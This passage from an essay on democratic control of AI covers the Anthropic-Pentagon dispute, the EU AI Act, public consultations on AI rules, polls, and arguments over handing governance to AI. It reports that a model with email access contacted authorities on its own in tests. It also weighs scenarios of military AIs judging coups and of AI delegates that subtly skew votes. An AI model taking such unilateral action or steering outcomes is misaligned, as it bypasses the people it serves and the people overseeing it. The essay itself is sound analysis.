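Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A few days later, Emil Michael ruled out the company's return to the Pentagon (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,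 2026). Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). The sanctions don't seem to have deterred investors, who put $81.3 billion into the company when it joined the stock market on 19 November.

### If the government is the one abusing power

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the Pentagon on democratic grounds, arguing that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. The think tank adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This argument is strong because nobody elected Amodei, and soldiers could die if he misjudged what they needed. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had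 wanted the department to call it for permission whenever the department needed an exception to the restrictions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even having to call for permission would be alarming during a missile attack.

The argument is weaker if officials themselves abuse power. In practice, "all lawful uses" means whatever the government's own lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine such records into a profile of every critic of the president, and each purchase might be legal. Congress has never voted for such profiling, and voters can't punish a programme they don't know about. Robodebt was unlawful from the start, yet it took more than four years to stop, even though its victims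 had letters proving it existed. Secret surveillance could be harder to challenge because its targets would have no letter to take to a lawyer.

Anthropic's case for refusing rests on a more modest freedom, a business's right to decline work it thinks is wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Such a refusal isn't a veto while others will do the job, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It would come much closer to a veto if one company had the only capable model, or if every developer refused the same lawful request, as with the assistants that all refuse to buy meat.

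A company's refusal is also a poor defence against a government determined to abuse its power. The restrictions on Claude were promises in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked the model to do, so it might never have found out if officials had secretly broken the terms. Another supplier may have fewer scruples, or the same one may drop its scruples when its shareholders want the contract. A refusal still has some value as a first obstacle, because mass surveillance used to need thousands of people, any of whom could object or talk to a journalist, and automation removes most of them.

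The Pentagon should therefore be free to buy its AI elsewhere, which Judge Lin said nobody disputed, and a company should be free to turn the work down. Punishing the company in its dealings with everyone else is much harder to defend, because other suppliers will learn not to object. The ruling should worry supporters of either party. Seventeen former national security officials who supported a rehearing warned that it would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that falls out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

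Neither Hegseth nor Amodei should decide how far AI may watch Americans or kill without a human decision. Congress could settle both questions by statute, which would bind every supplier and administration until a later Congress changed it. So far it has looked mainly at how the Pentagon can punish companies that refuse its terms. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

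### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most detailed law on human control of AI decisions. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit claims, grade students or help the police. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop the system. Agencies and companies that use them must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or body, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

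These duties were to apply in August 2026, but in July an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act might not have applied to all three failures. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's division by 26 and might not have covered Ofqual's formula. It would be much more likely to cover the Dutch algorithm, which learned from data. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

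A European rule in force since 2018 gives people a general right not to face decisions with legal effects that a machine made alone. An agency can try to avoid that rule by having an official approve each result. Susienka describes how human judgment can give way to COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its predictions were supposed to be one consideration among several, but they have often become the deciding one. She also cites research showing that professionals tend to follow an AI system's recommendation even when they know its limitations. The AI Act requires developers to make overseers aware of this tendency, but awareness may not help an official who has three minutes for each file and a manager who wants the backlog cleared. Auditors could test the oversight by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the officials catch.

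A law of this kind is a democratic constraint, but it sets a general rule in advance instead of putting each case to a public vote. This spares a family in a dispute over childcare benefit the kind of prejudice that some immigrants faced in Swiss citizenship ballots. Kolt and colleagues add that law has fairly robust methods for balancing competing interests and adapting old rules to new conditions, which a series of separate votes would lack.

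The public has less control over such a law than over a vote. Officials and judges decide what "effective oversight" means in practice, and legislators can delay protections. Europeans did not vote on the 16-month postponement for benefits and education. Those who object must wait until 2029 to vote against the members of the European Parliament who supported it.

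## When the public was asked to set rules for AI

Some companies have consulted the public without waiting for legislators. Most of the consultations on AI date from 2023 or later. Facebook had made the strongest promise earlier, when it said that its users' votes could bind the company, but only under a condition that users never came close to meeting.

### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

In February 2009, after users protested against a change to its terms of use, Facebook (2009) announced that it would let them vote on its policies. The result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. Facebook alone would still decide the timing and rollout of its products.

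*A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, reports that after the first vote, Facebook put a policy change to a vote only if it attracted 7,000 comments. Only two of the next eleven proposals did.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 0.3% | About 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
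| June 2012 | 342,632 | Under 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and abolished voting |

The first vote caused little trouble because most voters agreed with Facebook, which adopted the new terms despite the low turnout (Ortutay, 2009). A Facebook lawyer said then that the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future*. The threshold was still 30 per cent in June 2012, when 297,883 people voted to keep the existing policies and Facebook treated their votes as advice (announcement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*). By December, a binding result would have required about 318 million voters, more than the population of the United States.

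In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) wrote on Facebook's behalf that the company had made "substantial efforts" to inform users by email and in their news feeds. But some users reported finding the notice in a spam folder or receiving it after voting had closed. Engelmann and colleagues point out that Facebook knew how to raise turnout, because it had tested messages about voting on 61 million people during the 2010 American congressional elections. It didn't use such methods for its own vote.

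We can't infer from the 88 per cent what a billion users wanted, since the people who voted were mostly those who cared enough to object. But the threshold favoured Facebook, because opponents had to recruit hundreds of millions of voters and the company could win if nobody voted. A random sample of a few thousand users would have measured opinion better, and Facebook could have promised to follow the result.

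Facebook said it was abolishing the votes because the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). That was fair, since the privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website to help people reach the trigger, and many of them pasted identical text. They did so because Facebook had given them no way to get a vote other than reaching 7,000 comments.

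### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, ran an experiment to find out whether a developer could train a model on principles that members of the public had written. They did not promise that the experiment would bind anyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

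They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't allow them to balance the sample by race. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is a mild form of the competence test that Brennan wants for voters, since it kept the people who knew least about AI from helping to write its rules.

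Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant.

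The researchers rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a newer model with access to email had sometimes contacted the authorities in tests when it found apparent fraud. Whether an AI should do this is now a serious question, and the public had raised it two years earlier. Developers ought to keep a list of the rules they drop as unworkable and ask about them again when the technology changes.

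To choose among the surviving statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two chances together. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one would score 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was about 0.72, so this one would be left out, even with the support of 83 per cent of all participants. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74 and be included.

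This protects a minority much better than a simple majority vote does. Even if everyone in the larger group backed a statement, about 107 people in the smaller group could keep it out by disagreeing or passing. But the constitution therefore leaves out most of what people argue about. Participants still agreed on a great deal. On the typical statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, though some ideas, such as that an AI should be respectful, are easy to agree with.

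The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose this cut-off partly to make the training more likely to work, and it had no democratic basis. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

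Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than banned bad behaviour.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
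| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The ratings in the last two rows use the Elo scale from chess. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the standard model for harmlessness about 53 times in 100. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the helpfulness gap was well within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on bias, and the largest improvement there may reflect the public's concern for disability.

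On questions from opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. It answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. People who want an impartial assistant evidently don't want it to repeat their own views, so how closely a model's opinions match the average citizen's is a poor measure of public control.

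None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such documents, notes that nobody had investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle. The public also had no say in what happens when two principles conflict. Participants could ask for both honesty and kindness, but the model had to balance the two when, for example, a user asked whether his novel was any good.

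### OpenAI's ten teams and its 2025 survey

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 1,000 teams applied.

The teams used different methods. One, which included Sara Fish and Paul Gölz, used a language model to condense people's written opinions on personalised chatbots into five statements, chosen so that every sizeable group would have one that reflected its views. In a trial with 100 Americans, 84 felt that the five statements represented them very well. This method preserves disagreement that the scoring rule in Collective Constitutional AI tends to filter out. Another team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when someone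 asks for advice on a subject such as abortion, and then which of the resulting values was wiser. Some 89 per cent thought the outcome was fair, even if the group hadn't preferred their own value. That is encouraging, because a divided public needs rules that the losing side will accept, but these participants had little at stake in a disagreement about a chatbot.

Two years later, OpenAI went further and changed its rules in response to a survey. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed answers to sensitive questions. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts with four possible answers to each, ranked the answers and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

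The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is not necessarily a strong endorsement, because even people who disagree about a great deal will agree that some answers are terrible. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random choices would have matched 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had previously learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

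Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

One change OpenAI adopted clarified that a model may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, according to a summary by LLMBase. OpenAI rejected two things that many participants wanted, political content tailored to particular people or groups and erotica for adults, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI said it did so because participants had judged each answer separately, without thinking about mass political persuasion, children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent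 on a chatbot.

These are reasonable worries. Evidence suggests that tailoring an argument adds little to its persuasive effect, so the first refusal may prevent less harm than it appears to, but nobody should settle the matter by asking people whether they like a particular answer. On both questions, the public was more permissive than the company. A binding vote might therefore have loosened the limits on these subjects, although people who call for democratic control of AI usually expect it to tighten them.

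OpenAI didn't go back to the participants to ask whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also kept control of the timing. In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI published the study, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company then postponed the change, although the public's preference hadn't changed as far as anyone knew.

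### Discussion forums and a trial with kidneys

Meta's exercises have given people more time to think. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab first ran online small-group discussions on bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. They then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In the 2023 forum, most participants in every country accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, provided that users were told. A company that quoted this finding without the condition would be claiming approval that participants hadn't given. Rose, who worked on policy at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the forums have since grown into a project involving several companies.

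A study of kidney exchange came closer than any of this to deciding who lives. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. In an exchange, one patient's relative donates to a stranger, and the stranger's relative donates in return. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the choice between them determines which patients get a kidney.

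In 2018, Rachel Freedman and colleagues proposed using the public's judgments to break ties in software that matches kidney donors with patients. They first asked people online which facts about a patient should count. They then described eight imaginary patients, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Nearly 300 people compared every possible pair and chose which patient should get a kidney. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each type of patient, much as developers calculate a reward model's scores from raters' comparisons. The software still maximized the number of transplants, and used the scores only to choose between sets of transplants of the same size.

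In simulations, patients who were young, healthy and drank little received kidneys more often and other patients less often, while the total number of transplants stayed the same. This is a clever way to introduce lay judgement into a dangerous decision, since the public's preferences can't reduce the total number of lives saved, though they can lead to a particular patient's death. The respondents never met a 70-year-old who needed a kidney, and nobody asked them why they ranked heavy drinkers lower. Some may have expected heavy drinkers to ruin the new kidney, which is a medical question. Others may have thought drinkers deserved their illness, which a legislature might not want an algorithm to take into account. Germany's rule for self-driving cars, if applied here, would forbid using age at all.

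The researchers also decided for themselves that the number of transplants should come first. That decision mattered more than anything the respondents chose, though most people would surely agree with it. Patients, doctors and donors' families argued about such questions in the long consultation on kidneys from dead donors.

### Who keeps the last word

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that exercises like these misunderstand democracy. In Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, he notes that OpenAI's grants were for experiments that wouldn't bind the company, and he sums up its request as "could we please have democracy, only without the politics?" He thinks OpenAI would rather not take the blame for answering its sample questions, such as when an AI should criticise public figures. None of the questions threatened its profits.

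Farrell's alternative is organised power. In 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike partly because film studios wanted to use AI copies of actors indefinitely. After nearly four months, the studios agreed to terms on consent and payment. The studios couldn't make films without actors, so the actors didn't have to persuade them that the rules were wise. Farrell expects this victory to do more to democratise AI than any number of OpenAI competitions.

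It was certainly more of a constraint, but a union speaks for its members, and film audiences had no say. Many people affected by AI also can't strike because they have nothing to withhold, such as a man whose benefit claim an algorithm has rejected.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, calls Collective Constitutional AI "little more than dressed up 'market research'" because Anthropic alone decided what to do with the results. He also objects that the companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it. In reply to an Axios report in November 2026, Amodei said he had always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely answered that such a process would have started with the decision whether to build AI.

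Lovely is right that no developer has put that decision to the public. A company could hardly do so on its own, because if 1,000 randomly chosen Americans told Anthropic to stop, its competitors would carry on. This is an argument for a law that covers all developers, but companies should still ask the public about decisions they control, such as whether to release their next model.

Some of the people who run these exercises agree with much of the criticism. Divya Siddarth, who heads the Collective Intelligence Project and helped lead the Anthropic experiment, says in *AI + Democracy* (2025) that public input helps people with different values find rules they can accept, and tells developers things they wouldn't otherwise know. But she thinks it does little to constrain power, noting that "all of these things we did voluntarily."

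The best defence of the trials is that somebody has to test the methods before anyone relies on them. In 2023, nobody knew whether a model trained on the public's principles would work. Binding a widely used product to the result would have been reckless, because this was a first attempt, its sample excluded people unfamiliar with AI, and its cut-off was copied from the company's own document. The trials also exposed faults that later organisers can correct, such as having no procedure for settling conflicts between principles. Rose adds that the public can set values and priorities while experts work out how to apply them, so public input needn't replace expertise.

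This defence gets weaker every year that the tests don't lead to a commitment. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore complains that the tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in it. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Neither company has said what result would persuade it to accept a decision it disliked. Until one does, these exercises resemble market research in the respect that matters to Lovely, though they are much more careful than most of it.

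### What people tell pollsters

The criticism would matter less if most people were content to leave AI to the companies. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

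The second condition gives the public something like a veto, with prohibition as the default. But the statement doesn't say how anyone would measure buy-in, how much would be enough, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of Nigerians.

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. About 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent backed what the institute calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development, though a person who likes the current arrangements might hesitate to endorse anything labelled "unregulated". The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety with people who would never accept it, so it only partly supports Lovely's claim that no public would choose to build such a system.

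Gallup's spring 2025 poll is more informative because it presented a trade-off. Gallup asked people whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that means developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

People can want rules for AI without wanting to write them. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 55 per cent of Americans would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Many of them would be satisfied with an off switch and might have no interest in joining a citizens' assembly. Rose reported in June 2026 that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. But he also cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts to set limits on AI more than they trusted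 either the federal government or the industry. That finding casts doubt on the assumption that the public wants elected politicians in charge, though it is compatible with democratic control if the public can appoint and dismiss the experts.

Opinion outside America is harder to summarise. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed people in 70 countries and found that 43 per cent would use AI for emotional support, while about a quarter would accept a romantic relationship with an AI. Religious people were much more opposed, and answers varied widely between countries. Siddarth concludes that different places may need different rules. But these figures are weak evidence about who should make the rules, because someone can disapprove of romantic relationships with AI and still think the government shouldn't regulate them.

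Polls also record answers from people who have barely considered the question. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of people questioned in and around Cincinnati gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. Most people haven't thought much about superintelligence. A sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about 2 points, but that reflects only the chance involved in picking the sample, not how answers would change if people heard the arguments that a ban would delay cures for diseases or that China might ignore it. At America in One Room, a weekend of discussion halved support for one immigration policy among Republican participants.

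Polls like these justify putting AI on the political agenda, and they make it hard for a developer to claim that the public is happy. But they can't provide the "buy-in" the statement requires. For that, people would need specific options, time to hear the objections, and some reason to believe their answer would count.

### Money or reputation

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to give the public's answer some force. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards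 and Innovation, a government agency, would test how models behaved under each constitution, and could ask the council to amend one if the technology changed.

The council would have leverage over AI companies because federal contracts are worth a lot of money. A company could still reject the council's standard and sell to everyone else, but Frazier expects other large customers to start asking for it too. His plan also offers a way to settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the council chose constitutions that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, the limit would come from a body that represents the public, and no supplier could win a contract by dropping it. The Pentagon would presumably fight this as hard as it fought Anthropic, and Frazier doesn't say whether the military would be exempt.

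The weak point in Frazier's proposal is that the council selects constitutions but doesn't write them. This saves time but lets the companies keep some power by setting the options. The route for public drafts helps, but the electronic signatures would need checking, given the fake comments submitted on net neutrality. The council should at least be able to send a draft back with a clause struck out. It also couldn't vote against building a system, only against the government buying one.

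Landemore's plan in the American magazine Noema is far larger and has less legal force. She would begin by consulting people worldwide through the chatbots they already use (ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026). The chatbots would ask people what they want from AI, what they would never allow it to do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagree. People around the world would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI moderators. National citizens' assemblies and referendums would follow if time allowed, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the result.

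| | Frazier's council | Landemore's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Potentially hundreds of millions of chatbot users, then assemblies |
| What they produce | A choice of three constitutions | One global constitution, with regional differences |
| Who supplies the options | Companies, researchers and petitioners | Participants, through AI summaries |
| Why anyone would comply | Federal contracts | Reputation, and possibly access to chips and joint research |
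| Could it say "don't build this"? | No | Yes, but it couldn't enforce it |

Landemore compares the document's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. The comparison fairly reflects the document's limits. It also suggests that the benefits might take a long time, since the Declaration dates from 1948 and she says that many of its signatories violate it daily.

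Her fast first stage would lack force, but I worry more about who would run it. The companies would use their own models to ask the questions and write the summary. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed, and tend to flatten moral differences. Chatbots can also change people's minds during a conversation. And having many users doesn't guarantee participation. When Facebook held a vote, fewer than one in 1,000 of its billion users took part. It would be safer to invite a random sample of people in each country, including some who have never used a chatbot, and have an independent body publish the raw answers so that others could write their own summaries.

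Neither plan has to depend on the companies' goodwill if a government commits itself first. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66 per cent voted for the change in May 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without a filter", then rejected some of them and weakened others. Both groups were chosen by lot and studied their subject for months, but the Irish government had to obey the referendum result, while Macron could decide what to do with the convention's proposals.

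## If an AI decides better than voters

Suppose years of testing had shown that an AI system makes more accurate decisions than any electorate and has better intentions than any politician. The usual objection that machines make mistakes would then be much weaker, and defenders of democracy would have to explain why voters should still be able to overrule the system. No existing system fits this description.

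The blogger Scott Alexander argued in October 2026 that if an AI decides better than voters, people might do well to hand over power. He rejects what he calls successionism, the view that AIs should replace humans or override their interests. He thinks handover could serve human interests, because he sees the state as a provider of services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, cities would use robots. Politicians call the president a public servant, and Alexander asks why the president should be exempt from the same kind of replacement.

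Comparing an AI that governs to a rubbish collector or a gardener leaves out much of what a state does. A rubbish collector doesn't set taxes or decide whom to imprison, and a family that hires a gardener still decides whether to grow roses or vegetables.

Alexander's other, stronger argument is that AI may remove a check on tyranny. Officials can't make themselves tyrants today because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and both can refuse. If AI replaces both, a president who wants to close Congress would need only the codes that control the machines. Requiring several officials to approve each order might not help. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff held the codes together, they could share power among themselves. Alexander adds that the defenders of freedom would have to win every time, because a dictator would need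 only one victory.

### From loyal soldiers to a machine god

Alexander describes five versions of handover, starting with the weakest. The first three and the last show how far the argument can go.

In the weakest version, developers would train military AIs to be loyal to democracy rather than to any president or general. These AIs would refuse to join a coup, no matter who ordered it. Alexander points out that free countries already depend on their soldiers' belief in democracy, so he sees this as a more permanent form of an existing safeguard.

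He calls this version "Kemalist AI", and the precedent is worrying. Turkey's officers saw themselves as guardians of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, but in 1960 they overthrew an elected government, and the next year the new regime hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. An army loyal to democracy has to judge who is threatening democracy. Human soldiers at least judge separately, whereas copies of one model would probably all make the same judgment. The risk would be smaller if the machines could refuse an order but never start an operation themselves.

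Alexander next imagines a constitutional amendment that lets a perfectly aligned future version of Claude run for president in 2028 against JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This Claude can't lie, it takes advice from people wiser than itself, and its policies are closer to yours than any rival's. He asks whether you would vote for it, and he thinks refusing would lead to deaths, given how bad current politicians are.

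It wouldn't be absurd for voters to elect an AI president. If it served a fixed term alongside a working Congress and courts, voters could still remove it, so they would give up much less power than in a full handover. But they would have to accept the AI's virtues without proof, and whoever controlled its training would in effect be running for president too. The AI could also talk privately with every voter in the country, and AI has already proved more persuasive than champion debaters. An electoral authority would need to supervise both its training and its conversations with voters.

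The third version gives each citizen an AI delegate, because elected representatives can be corrupt and voters rarely have time to study complicated bills. In California, Alexander says, interest groups keep trying to hide expensive favours in ballot measures with attractive names. A citizen would train the delegate by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit and a few points of disagreement. The delegate would negotiate with other people's delegates and vote as the citizen would if they had better information and unlimited time. The citizen could overrule it on any issue.

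This keeps political equality, since everyone has one delegate. But "as you would vote if you knew more" gives the delegate a lot of freedom. A woman who opposes a new prison might learn that her delegate voted for it on the grounds that she would have changed her mind after reading 400 pages of evidence. The delegate may be right, but nobody can check. Delegates could also share the same errors. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a bill and every delegate runs on the same company's model. If a slant in the model moves one in 25 of the opponents' delegates to the other side, the bill passes by 52 per cent to 48, and few of their owners will notice. Using several suppliers would help, as would sending each citizen a monthly list of the votes they are most likely to dispute.

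Alexander calls the strongest version "God". Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. They would then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was benevolent. Voters who misjudged an AI president could correct their mistake at the next election, but they would have no such chance after handing control to a godlike AI.

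In *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, Henry Farrell objects to describing AI as a god. He discusses AI 2040, a proposal by several well-known AI safety writers that Teslo considers the most concrete account of handover. In Farrell's summary, governments slow AI down and tame it, after which people have gods as servants and start spreading to nearby galaxies within two decades. He finds this unconvincing and thinks the metaphor discards information that people need to make policy. He has a point. A real system would be excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others, whereas a god makes no mistakes, so nobody needs a way to appeal its decisions. The metaphor therefore leaves out most of the reasons for limiting an AI's power.

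### The quarrel of November 2026

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, is one of the best-known opponents of handing control to AI. He adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. In the lecture, he argued that many people in the AI industry expect machines to take over companies and governments, and accept this because they think it is inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

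Ball replied that these people have been wrong about the pace of change. Five or ten years ago, most of them would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but employment is a poor measure of how much control people have. A bank could keep all its loan officers and have them approve whatever its software recommends. Ball also admitted he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete companies run by people, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

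The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball's remedies in the lecture included restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. This would leave very few humans in charge, which is the danger that led Alexander to propose handover. "Human control" is therefore an incomplete answer until its supporters say which humans they mean and who can remove them.

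Teslo objects to the lack of consent. An employee of a large AI company told her that he expected humanity to be permanently disempowered, though he didn't want it, and she can't see at what point most people would get to agree to this. Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects more fundamentally in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, arguing that no person or society has a single will for an AI to serve. Each is a coalition of conflicting wills, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. In a democracy, the losers can try again at the next election.

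On 25 November, the dispute became one between companies. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so readers can't judge how many employees hold the view or whether the sources had reasons to embarrass the company.

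The evidence Mills could name was weaker. A slide from several years earlier, made public in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse than AI, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

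Amodei replied the same day in a statement that NDTV Profit reproduced in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions. He said that even if they were right, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said the Axios story had confused governing society with automating a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on automating tasks was mixed. For example, he wanted limits on AI systems that build their own successors and thought it might be right to slow deployments that destroy many jobs.

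Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its story. She also notes that Sam Altman had called a handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, so he and his rival Dario Amodei publicly agreed. Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

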